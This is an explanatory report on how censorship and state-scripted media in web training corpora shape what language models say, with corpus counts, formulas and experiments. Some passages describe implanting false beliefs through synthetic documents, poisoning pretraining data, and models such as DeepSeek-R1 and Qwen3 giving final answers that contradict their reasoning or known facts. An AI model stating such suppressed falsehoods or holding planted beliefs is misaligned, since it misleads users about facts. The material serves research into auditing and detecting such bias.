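# How censorship in training corpora shapes what language models believe, and whether it can be detected

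## How censorship reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text. Its developers give it an enormous body of writing, called a corpus, and training software adjusts the program until it can guess fairly well what comes next in almost any passage. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. Nobody enters facts into them by hand, so whatever a model can state about a massacre or a president comes from documents that people wrote and that had not been taken down when a developer collected them.

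Governments interfere with the supply of training text. "Curation" means any selection, removal or addition that shapes a body of training text, such as a developer's removal of spam. "Censorship" means only the removal or prevention of text under state pressure, including cuts that authors and platforms make to their own material. "Sanitised text" is the text that remains after censorship. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, coined the term "censorship bias" for the tendency a model can learn from sanitised text to reflect permitted views and omit prohibited ones.

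Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that state control of the media affects language models by changing the text on the open web, which companies in other countries train on. They say public debate about politics in AI overlooks this route because it mostly concerns who owns a model or which government regulates its maker. They think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but they worry that states will start to use it on purpose.

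### From web pages to a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the web, then remove duplicates and harmful material and try to balance topics and sources. The next stage is pretraining, the first and largest part of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model.

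A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve and penalizes the others. In post-training, the developer also decides what the assistant will and will not say. Researchers can also use continued pretraining, which trains a finished model on additional raw text. This takes far less computing power than training a new model, and it lets them see how a particular batch of documents affects the model.

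Finally, the developer builds a service around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. Such a system may include filters that block questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user.

A state can act at any of these points, but each requires different powers. It can affect pretraining just by changing what is on the web, and the developer may be in another country and never know. To affect post-training or the output filters, it needs power over the company, as China has through its rules for AI developers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes controls in Chinese models both in training and in filters on the model's API.

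A filter sits outside the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer doesn't get the filter, but they do get the effects of post-training, which are stored in the weights. Those effects can also pass to other models. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to models distilled from it, meaning models that learned by imitating R1's outputs. It seems to carry over only partially, though. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, built on Meta's Llama, and found that it produced falsehoods on sensitive Chinese topics significantly less often than R1 did. They suspect this is because the underlying Llama model was uncensored.

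### Deleting, deterring and flooding

The usual vocabulary for online censorship comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose Harvard dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), sorted the methods into the three categories in its title. Fear works when people know what they may not say and what will happen if they say it. Friction makes information harder to reach, for instance by slowing a website or burying a search result. Flooding crowds information out with other material. Roberts said in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that even small obstacles to access have a big effect, because most people are too busy or not interested enough in politics to go looking.

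Roberts was writing about how censorship affects readers. Its effect on a training corpus depends on whether a text exists where a crawler (software that copies web pages in bulk) can find it, and on how much other text surrounds it. A slow connection in Chengdu doesn't affect a crawler in Virginia, but deletion, deterrence and flooding change what the crawler collects.

Censors can delete text after it is published. In China, social media companies employ the censors, who take direction from the government and increasingly use automatic tools. Since February 2026, India has given platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove anything the authorities flag, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a survey for the research and advocacy group Freedom House. Censors can also prevent text from being published. Baidu Baike, a Chinese counterpart to Wikipedia,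 reviews every edit before publication and allows only government media as sources on sensitive pages, according to *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021).

Deterrence stops people from writing the text at all. According to Freedom House data reported in *Global internet freedom declines for 15th consecutive year* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), authorities in at least 57 of 72 countries arrested or imprisoned people for online expression in the year to May 2025, a record. Vesteinsson writes that Iran imprisoned around 50,000 people during the protests of January 2026, some of whom had only posted on social media. Real-name rules also deter people, though less visibly. Baidu Baike requires editors to register under their real names, whereas Wikipedia lets them stay anonymous. Deterrence is the hardest of these methods to study because there is no text to recover, whereas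 a deleted post may survive in somebody's archive.

Blocking a website can affect a training corpus by reducing what people write for the site. Chinese-language Wikipedia has been inaccessible from mainland China since May 2015, though crawlers outside the country can still read it. Yang and Roberts cite evidence that an earlier block, in 2005, was followed by a fall in contributions from users in mainland China and also from users who were not blocked, who apparently had fewer readers to write for.

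Flooding adds official text to the web. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have escaped the financial trouble of the commercial press and often keep their articles free, while traditional producers of high-quality content are making theirs harder to get. This makes official text unusually easy to collect. Repeated copies of an editorial, which a human reader would skip, all count in training unless the developer has removed the duplicates. Roberts explained to Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding redirect internet users without making the censorship obvious. A developer who downloads the resulting web is not much better placed to notice the censorship than those users.

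### The arithmetic of curation

One formula covers all of this:

q(x) = (1 − λ) · p(x)s(x)/Z + λ · r(x)

Here x is a document, and q(x) is the probability of drawing it from the model's training corpus. The distribution p(x) describes what people would have written without censorship. The probability that a document someone would have written ends up in the corpus is s(x), so deterrence and deletion both lower it. The values of p(x)s(x) over all documents add up to less than 1, and dividing by their sum, the normalising constant Z, brings the total back to 1. Official text has its own distribution, r(x), and makes up a share λ of the final corpus.

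In an invented example, the people of a province would, if left alone, write 1,000 documents about their governor, 700 of them critical and 300 favourable. Censors delete 95% of the critical ones and none of the others, which leaves 35 critical documents out of 335, about 10%. The government then publishes 665 favourable documents of its own, which brings the total back to 1,000 and reduces the critical share to 3.5%. In the formula, s is 0.05 for a critical document and 1 for a favourable one, Z is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335, and λ is 0.665.

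| | Critical | Favourable | Official | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| Deletion only | 35 | 300 | 0 | 10.4% |
| Flooding only | 700 | 300 | 665 | 42% |
| Deletion and flooding | 35 | 300 | 665 | 3.5% |

Deletion and flooding, which Waight and colleagues call "twin powers", multiply each other's effect. A government that relied on flooding alone would need 19,000 official documents to reduce the share of critical documents to 3.5%, nearly 29 times as many as it would need after deletion.

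Quite different histories can produce the same corpus. Suppose a province has 700 critics who would each write one document. If half of them keep quiet and censors delete 90% of what the other half write, 35 documents remain. The corpus would also contain 35 documents if only 35 people had anything bad to write and censors deleted nothing. This is one reason why a model's outputs cannot identify curation without some reference for comparison.

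The formula is a simplification. Nobody observes p, and people who live among official text quote it and adapt to it, so p and r are harder to separate in practice than in the formula.

### Why answers follow the shares, and where they stop

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards q. For each token, the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose every document about the governor at some point turns either critical or favourable. With criticism at 3.5%, a model that predicts criticism 3.5% of the time incurs an average penalty of about 0.22 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A model that still predicted the original 70% would incur about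 1.69 bits, so training pushes the model strongly towards predicting 3.5%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and mathematics problems. Each problem in the main corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct answers got about half the probability (44% to 49%, depending on model size), and most of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the compared answers were the same length. In a related corpus, the models preferred the false solution when it was more common, favoring it in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

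When the wrong answers followed no common rule, the largest of the main models, with 86 million weights, gave the correct ones 59% of the probability. The models therefore slightly favored correct answers over inconsistent errors, but mostly didn't favor them over consistent ones. Official scripts are designed to agree with one another, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence where they phrase their key ideas consistently. However, Krestnikov tested artificial problems on models of at most about 3 billion weights, and makes no claims about commercial systems.

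One reason answers need not match the shares exactly is that a model can fail to learn from text whose share falls below a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about the invented people when their biographies made up a quarter of the mix or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had gone through each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers explain that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the total error most. The threshold falls as models grow, so a large commercial model can learn from far smaller shares than these. But for a small enough model, removing most of the text on a subject may have much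 the same effect as removing all of it.

Models draw more heavily on training text in the language of the prompt, as Waight and colleagues note, so a government can supply a tiny part of the whole corpus and still dominate what a model learned about that government in one language. Some documents also influence a model more than others. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models resolved conflicting claims by how often each appeared, or by how trustworthy its source looked.

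Many services favour the most likely continuation when generating a reply, so a view with 10% of the probability may appear in much less than 10% of the answers. Post-training and the wording of the prompt also affect the reply. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicted something in the training text. The memorised answer was generally more likely with larger models and more frequent topics, but a change in phrasing could alter the result substantially, and post-training moved different families of models in different directions.

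### Absent, displaced and suppressed facts

Censorship can leave a fact in one of three conditions inside a model.

An absent fact is one the model never learned because the text containing it was missing from the training data. Baidu Baike has no page on the "June 4th Incident", the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error. A model that learned Chinese history only from that encyclopedia would have no article about the event to learn from, and no question could elicit the fact later.

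A fact is displaced when a false claim from the corpus replaces it in the model. The clearest example is a nonpolitical one about baking. Slocum and colleagues took a finished Llama model and trained it further on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents described a world in which people bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. After this training, the model gave 450°F as the baking temperature and worked from that figure.

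A suppressed fact is one that a model has learned but that its developers have trained it not to state. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually gives false answers to questions about the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It occasionally answers correctly, and Casademunt and colleagues take those answers as evidence that the model has learned the facts. That inference seems right to me, but a long run of wrong answers would not show whether a fact is absent, displaced or very thoroughly suppressed.

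When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, readers can sometimes see where the answer departs from that reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, found few outright refusals but frequent mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer, most often on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation.

### What it means for a model to believe something

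Researchers who say that a language model "believes" a claim are mostly referring to its behaviour. In this report, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim consistently across different wordings and relies on it in further reasoning. The tests do not depend on whether belief involves anything more than this.

Slocum and colleagues built a set of such tests, and the cake example shows how they work. Some tests check whether the claim affects other tasks. The researchers ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe heat-safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, then look for effects of the 450°F claim in the answers. Other tests check whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. The researchers tell the model that it was recently trained on something false, ask it to find the error in a passage containing the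 claim, or have a second model argue against the claim for four rounds.

Both kinds of test are necessary because a model can believe a claim to varying degrees. A forceful instruction at the start of a conversation made a model use a false claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when someone argued against it. A model that had learned a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when the researchers asked for a critique.

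*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put the same kinds of question to models trained with reinforcement learning to accept facts supplied in the prompt. Those models treated 74% to 100% of facts from two public datasets as true, without citing the prompt as their source. An auditor who finds a strange belief in a chatbot therefore has to consider both the training corpus and hidden instructions from the operator as possible sources.

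Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the most outlandish claims, the probe mostly classified the false version as true and the real fact as false, as one would expect if the fact had been displaced. If a fact is suppressed, a working probe should classify the model's false answer as false.

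Outsiders usually have no such access, because most large commercial developers keep their weights private. They have to rely on black-box audits, which test a model using only its inputs and outputs. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, asked chatbots identical questions in the Simplified characters of mainland China and the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and compared the replies.

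## How much state-controlled text is in training corpora

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep most of their training data secret, so researchers count state-controlled text in open corpora instead. Most of these corpora derive from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. OpenAI used Common Crawl to train GPT-3 and Meta used it to train Llama, so a cleaned-up version is a reasonable stand-in for part of what commercial models learn from.

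Estimates of how much state-controlled text a training corpus contains differ greatly depending on whether researchers search for the wording of known state text or the web addresses of known state outlets.

### Counting by wording

In the first of their paper's six studies, Waight and colleagues searched by wording for state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government scripts or selects, whether or not readers can tell. They used two collections from China. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these scripts. The other collection held 198,872 news items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The technology company Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

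The researchers compared both collections with the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned and de-duplicated corpus made from Common Crawl. They broke every document into all its runs of five consecutive words and measured how far the runs in two documents overlapped, using cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B)

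Two documents with nothing in common score 0 and identical ones score 1. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To match, a news article with 400 runs and a web page with 900 would need to share 120 runs. A single copied passage of 124 words would supply that many.

That threshold is low because a crawled page often contains advertisements or several stories. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other, or both from a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most of the matches therefore reflect copying, though some are accidental.

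About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The keyword rates are therefore a better guide than the overall rate to the training text behind a model's answers about Chinese leaders.

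Government sites and known Chinese news sites supplied 12.2% of the matching documents, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included the state news agency Xinhua and the central government's website, but also the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues may have missed some news sites, so the true share is probably a bit higher. Even so, a developer who blocked every government and news site they identified would still take in about 88% of the matching documents.

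The researchers think official phrasing reaches the corpus mostly by spreading across the Chinese internet, and less often from crawls of the outlets required to carry the scripts. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". By then, the text can't be identified as government-written from its web address, either by a developer or by training software.

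The matching documents outnumber those containing text from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 12 to 1 when both are counted the same way. Waight and colleagues matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles against the corpus, as they had done with state text, and found it in 0.13% of the documents. The paper's most quoted ratio is higher, about 41 to 1, because it counts state text wherever anyone copied it but Wikipedia text only at Wikipedia's own address, which supplies 0.04% of the documents. Developers can also add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data, so neither ratio applies directly to a finished model.

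The 1.64% could be too high or too low. Most matching pages copy only parts of a state text, so the share of words is lower than the share of documents. But the two collections cover only some of what the Chinese state scripts or selects, and the researchers say they caught "almost none" of the state's indirect effects, such as what journalists write when they know the official line. When they repeated the search with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts from the state television news, they found more matches for every keyword, including football and the weather, which Xinhua also covers.

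### Counting by outlet

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified state media articles by web address. They compiled 1,183 addresses, starting with State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They then extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora built from Common Crawl. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

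Many of these are repeats, since Common Crawl often collects the same page more than once. Removing the repeats leaves 58 million. An English state-media page appears nearly four times on average. FineWeb's makers kept such repeats because models trained on more thoroughly de-duplicated text performed worse.

Li and colleagues reduced the database's seven ratings to two, "controlled" and "independent". The BBC counts as independent, while Xinhua, Al Jazeera and Russia's RT count as controlled. The label describes government control of the outlet and doesn't imply that a given article is false.

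In English, the controlled share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rather different picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
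| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied only a slightly larger part of the English web in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half of what they supplied in early 2017. Independent outlets changed more, and nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues identify a likely cause for each of two jumps in the share of controlled pages relative to independent ones. Around 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, probably because publishers were telling crawlers not to collect them. These publishers were not under state pressure, so this is curation rather than censorship, but it also raises the controlled share of the corpus.

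The controlled share also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. A Voice of America story from 2014 therefore counts as controlled text. The agency accounts for about 9.2 million (58.3%) of the 15.7 million American pages in the English data, more than Russia's total of 8.26 million. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the exact figure of 93% depends on a recent judgement about American broadcasters.

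State media make up a much larger part of the web in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Of the Uyghur state-media pages, 58.5% come from controlled outlets and the rest from unrated ones, so controlled text is at least 10% of the Uyghur total. The corpus has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so a few active newsrooms can supply a large share of them. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.8% of those in Māori, but these all come from independent public broadcasters. A high share is therefore a sign of how little else is online in a language, and the outlets' ratings are needed to tell whether a government controls the text.

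Chinese is near the other end of the range, with state media at 0.2% of pages. That is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching wording, probably because searching by web address misses reposts. Known government and news sites supplied 12.2% of their matches, which would also come to 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The two teams used different corpora and different lists of sites, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, it suggests that counting by outlet underestimates the share of state-controlled text in any language where official text circulates widely.

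Li and colleagues also point out that all web pages may be the wrong baseline, since most have nothing to do with the news. A share of news pages would be more informative, but they didn't calculate one.

Their comparison of Russia and Ukraine gives some idea of how lopsided coverage of a subject can be. Russian state-controlled outlets supplied 215,984 distinct English articles and Ukrainian ones 4,066, a ratio of about 53 to 1. The researchers used language models to extract factual statements from the articles and sorted these into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of the topics contained only Russian material. Both sides covered Crimea, but the Russian outlets wrote that it "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. The numbers were closer in Russian and Ukrainian, at 31,000 articles to 17,951. These counts leave out private newspapers and independent broadcasters,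 which also wrote a great deal about Crimea in English, so a model's English sources on the war aren't 53 to 1 in Russia's favour.

### Looking text up is different from training on it

Li and colleagues also tested whether state media changes a model's answers when supplied through retrieval rather than training. In retrieval, a system looks up documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the prompt. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, asked in the claimants' languages and in English. They tested four models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

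The models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 set-ups, and more often in 2, when the models could draw on state media. They agreed more often in 7 of 8 set-ups when the models could draw on Wikipedia articles. The researchers use agreement with Wikipedia to measure factual accuracy, which gives the Wikipedia articles a built-in advantage.

The comparison between languages is less affected by that problem. In one set-up, a question in Russian brought up only Russian outlets, a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones, and so on. Answers diverged most when those outlets' articles were in English, the language they use for foreign audiences. With those English articles, two of the models agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when asked in the language of the country that holds a territory as when asked in the languages of its rivals. Answers were more consistent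 across languages when the models drew on all the claimants' media together.

The articles a model retrieves are not evidence of what it was trained on. A model can repeat a retrieved claim that was never in its training data, and it doesn't necessarily learn every claim in that data. A retrieved article affects one answer and has no further effect once the operator removes it from the database, while an article used in training continues to influence the model even if the original disappears from the web.

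### From the crawl to the model

Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow China's information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. Such text is therefore available to anyone who trains on the archive. The search didn't measure how much of it there is, since a single page was enough for a site to count. Common Crawl is also so large that it would be surprising if many of the sites were missing.

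Not every page in the archive ends up in a model's training data. Developers discard most of what crawlers collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran web pages with ordinary reader comments through the filters of an open training corpus, and only about 7% passed. Developers also choose which languages to include. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese that Waight and colleagues believe its training data contained next to no Chinese state-coordinated text, regardless of how much Common Crawl holds.

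CulturaX and FineWeb are better guides than the raw archive because their makers have already filtered them, but they aren't the corpora behind ChatGPT or Claude. The evidence that commercial models trained on state-controlled text is indirect. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, says the models can complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases when given the first half, and that newer models complete more.

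*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the balance of opinion in a corpus carries over to the model, focusing on left–right politics in English. It covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data is public. The researchers used language models to classify large random samples of the documents. About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the post-training data, political documents were rarer but the imbalance was greater, at up to 6.3 to 1.

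For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they then calculated a corpus's stance:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

This score runs from −1, when every document that takes a side is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. To find the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and instructions. Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. The weakest correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant. It was for Pythia, which often failed to give a usable answer.

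This is what one would expect if models absorb the balance of opinion in their data, but a correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence here than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and the four pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus, so its correlation with any corpus that correlates at 0.96 with that one must be at least 0.77, even if the model never trained on it. The study therefore can't show that a model takes its views from its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative and that changing the data might not change the model proportionally. Testing for a causal link would require training models on different text and comparing their answers.

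### Counting what is missing

Deleted text is much harder to measure than the text these searches count, because no search of a corpus will return it. In the formula for q(x), λ is the share of text that the state added, and a researcher with a good list of official documents can estimate it. Estimating s(x), the chance that a document survives, requires some record of what people wrote before censors removed any of it.

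Deletion also makes it harder to measure how much text the state has added. Suppose that 24 of every 100 documents about a leader match official text. If censors had removed half of the other documents, the official share without the deletions would have been 24 in 176, or about 14%. A researcher who sees only the 24% can't tell how much of it comes from scripting and how much from the deletion of other documents.

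Estimating how much text was deleted requires data from outside the corpus, such as an archive of censored posts. To build one, a researcher copies posts soon after they appear and later records which ones are gone. Dividing the number of surviving documents by the survival rate then estimates the original number. In the invented province described earlier, 35 critical documents survived a deletion rate of 95%, so the estimate would be 35 / 0.05 = 700, which is correct. A small error in the deletion rate matters more when censorship is heavier. In this example, a measured rate of 90% would give an estimate of 350, and 97.5% would give 1,400.

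Archives, too, miss posts that a platform blocked before publication or removed before anyone could copy them, as well as anything people were too frightened to write. They may also include posts that users took down for private reasons.

Lists of blocked pages are another outside record. They show which subjects a government worries about, and a researcher can look up each address in a corpus. However, a blocked page may still be in the corpus. For example, CulturaX includes Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is blocked in mainland China. The lists also don't include the articles that people there would have written for Wikipedia if it weren't blocked.

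Researchers can also compare a censored source with an uncensored one on the same subjects. For example, it is easy to notice that Baidu Baike has no entry on the killings of June 1989, because other encyclopedias have one. The comparison only works for events that somebody outside the censors' reach has written about. If only local people posted about a protest in a small town and censors removed every post, researchers would have no uncensored source to use.

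Because Common Crawl had kept pages from earlier years, Li and colleagues could see independent publishers leave the English web data. Comparing old and new crawls could in principle also reveal what a censored site has taken down. But Common Crawl visits only a sample of pages each month, so it will usually miss a post that censors delete within hours.

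## Experiments that train models on censored or state-scripted text

Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether a corpus gives a model its views, because they could not change the corpus. In a training experiment, researchers train otherwise identical models on different text and compare the results. Yang and Roberts made an early comparison of this kind in 2021, using much simpler technology than today's chatbots. Both later worked with Waight and colleagues to train a language model on news that the Chinese government had scripted.

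### Word associations in two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in their study). A program called Word2Vec processes a corpus and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, so "purse" ends up closer to "handbag" than to "airplane". Developers often download ready-made embeddings and build them into other software, such as programs that sort news stories. Word2Vec produces only one embedding per word, so the embedding for "democracy" blends every use of the word in the corpus, whereas a language model computes a new representation of a word for each sentence.

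The two political scientists compared embeddings that other researchers had trained, with the same program, on Baidu Baike and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Each list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A target word t gets the score

s(t) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

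and the difference between the encyclopedias, for a group of target words, is

effect size = (average s in Baidu Baike − average s in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of s

For example, if words about democracy score −0.02 on average in Baidu Baike and 0.03 in Wikipedia, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

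For most categories, three native speakers agreed on a central word, such as "election". The researchers took the 50 nearest words in each embedding and kept those on the same subject. For historical events and people the Communist Party denounces, they used names instead. They tried two lists of positive and negative words. One follows the Party's own claims, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The other comes from a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. Before comparing the two embeddings, they rescaled both to the same centre and spread.

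A negative number in the table means Baidu Baike's associations are less favourable than Wikipedia's. A dagger (†) marks a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction.

| Category | Expected sign | General evaluative words | Stability and chaos words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | + | 1.39† | 1.05† |
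| Praised figures | + | 1.17† | 0.59† |
| Social control | + | 0.68† | 0.70† |
| Surveillance | + | 0.73† | 0.09 |
| Historical events | + | 0.27† | 0.14 |
| Democracy | − | −0.56† | −0.50† |
| Elections | − | −0.33† | −0.27 |
| Freedom | − | 0.06 | −0.62† |
| Collective action | − | −0.09 | −0.66† |
| Denounced figures | − | 0.50 | −0.91† |

Eighteen of the 20 differences have the expected sign, and 14 have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Only democracy, social control, the Party and its praised leaders have p-values that low with both word lists. Words for freedom are closer to words for chaos and decline in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but no closer to unfavourable words in general. The effect for historical events is small, perhaps because the list combines events the Party celebrates, such as the Long March, with events it would rather people forgot, such as the Great Leap Forward and the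 killings of June 1989.

The results for the denounced figures are odd, because Baidu Baike associates them more closely than Wikipedia does with both chaos and favourable words. The result for favourable words has a one-sided p-value of 0.99, so a test in the opposite direction would have found it significant. Yang and Roberts suspect the cause is that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people. For two-thirds of the 18 figures they checked, Wikipedia had more pages linking to the figure, although Baidu Baike has 16 times as many entries. A lack of text may well be part of the explanation, but it would more naturally produce weak associations than strong ones in opposite directions.

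The researchers repeated the comparison with embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, instead of Baidu Baike. The pattern was similar, with effect sizes of −0.40 and −0.97 for democracy, and 1.39 and 1.22 for the Party.

### From associations to predictions

Yang and Roberts tested whether the choice of embedding affects working software by building programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three types of classifier, once with each embedding, on about 2,600 hand-labelled headlines from the Chinese news app Toutiao. They tested the classifiers on about 9,200 headlines from Google News that contained the politically sensitive words.

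Overall accuracy was nearly the same with the two embeddings. The best classifier, a small neural network called TextCNN, got 82.8% right with the Baidu Baike embedding and 81.6% with the Wikipedia one. But the mistakes differed. With Baidu Baike, the classifiers gave more negative labels to headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action, and more positive labels to headlines about leaders the Party praises. For example, human readers labelled the headline "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" positive. A classifier with the Wikipedia embedding did too, but the same classifier with the Baidu Baike embedding labelled it negative. The Wikipedia version also made mistakes, such as giving a positive label to a headline that blamed freedom for cancel culture.

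The differences shrank as the classifiers improved. The average gap in predicted sentiment across freedom, democracy, elections and collective action was 0.11 with the least accurate classifier and 0.04 with TextCNN. When the researchers added neutral headlines to the training and test sets, TextCNN's gaps in those four categories were no longer statistically significant, though its gap for praised leaders remained. A better classifier may rely less on the general associations of a word like "freedom" and more on the rest of the headline.

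This test has a cleaner design than the comparison of word associations. The classifiers, training labels and test headlines were the same, so the differences must come from the embeddings. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a political difference between the two sets of embeddings.

### Separating censorship from authors and coverage

It is much harder to show that censorship caused the embeddings to differ. Few people in mainland China get around the block on Wikipedia, so its Chinese-language editors must mostly live elsewhere. They might write about the Communist Party differently even if Baidu Baike had no censors. The two sites also cover different subjects at different lengths. And the block has reduced contributions to Wikipedia, so censorship has affected Wikipedia too.

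Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because it affects who becomes an editor, what editors know and what they are willing to write, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would look like. They consider Wikipedia the closest approximation. Censorship very probably explains part of the difference, since Baidu Baike requires government sources on sensitive pages and blocks some entries altogether, but the effect sizes also reflect every other difference between the two encyclopedias.

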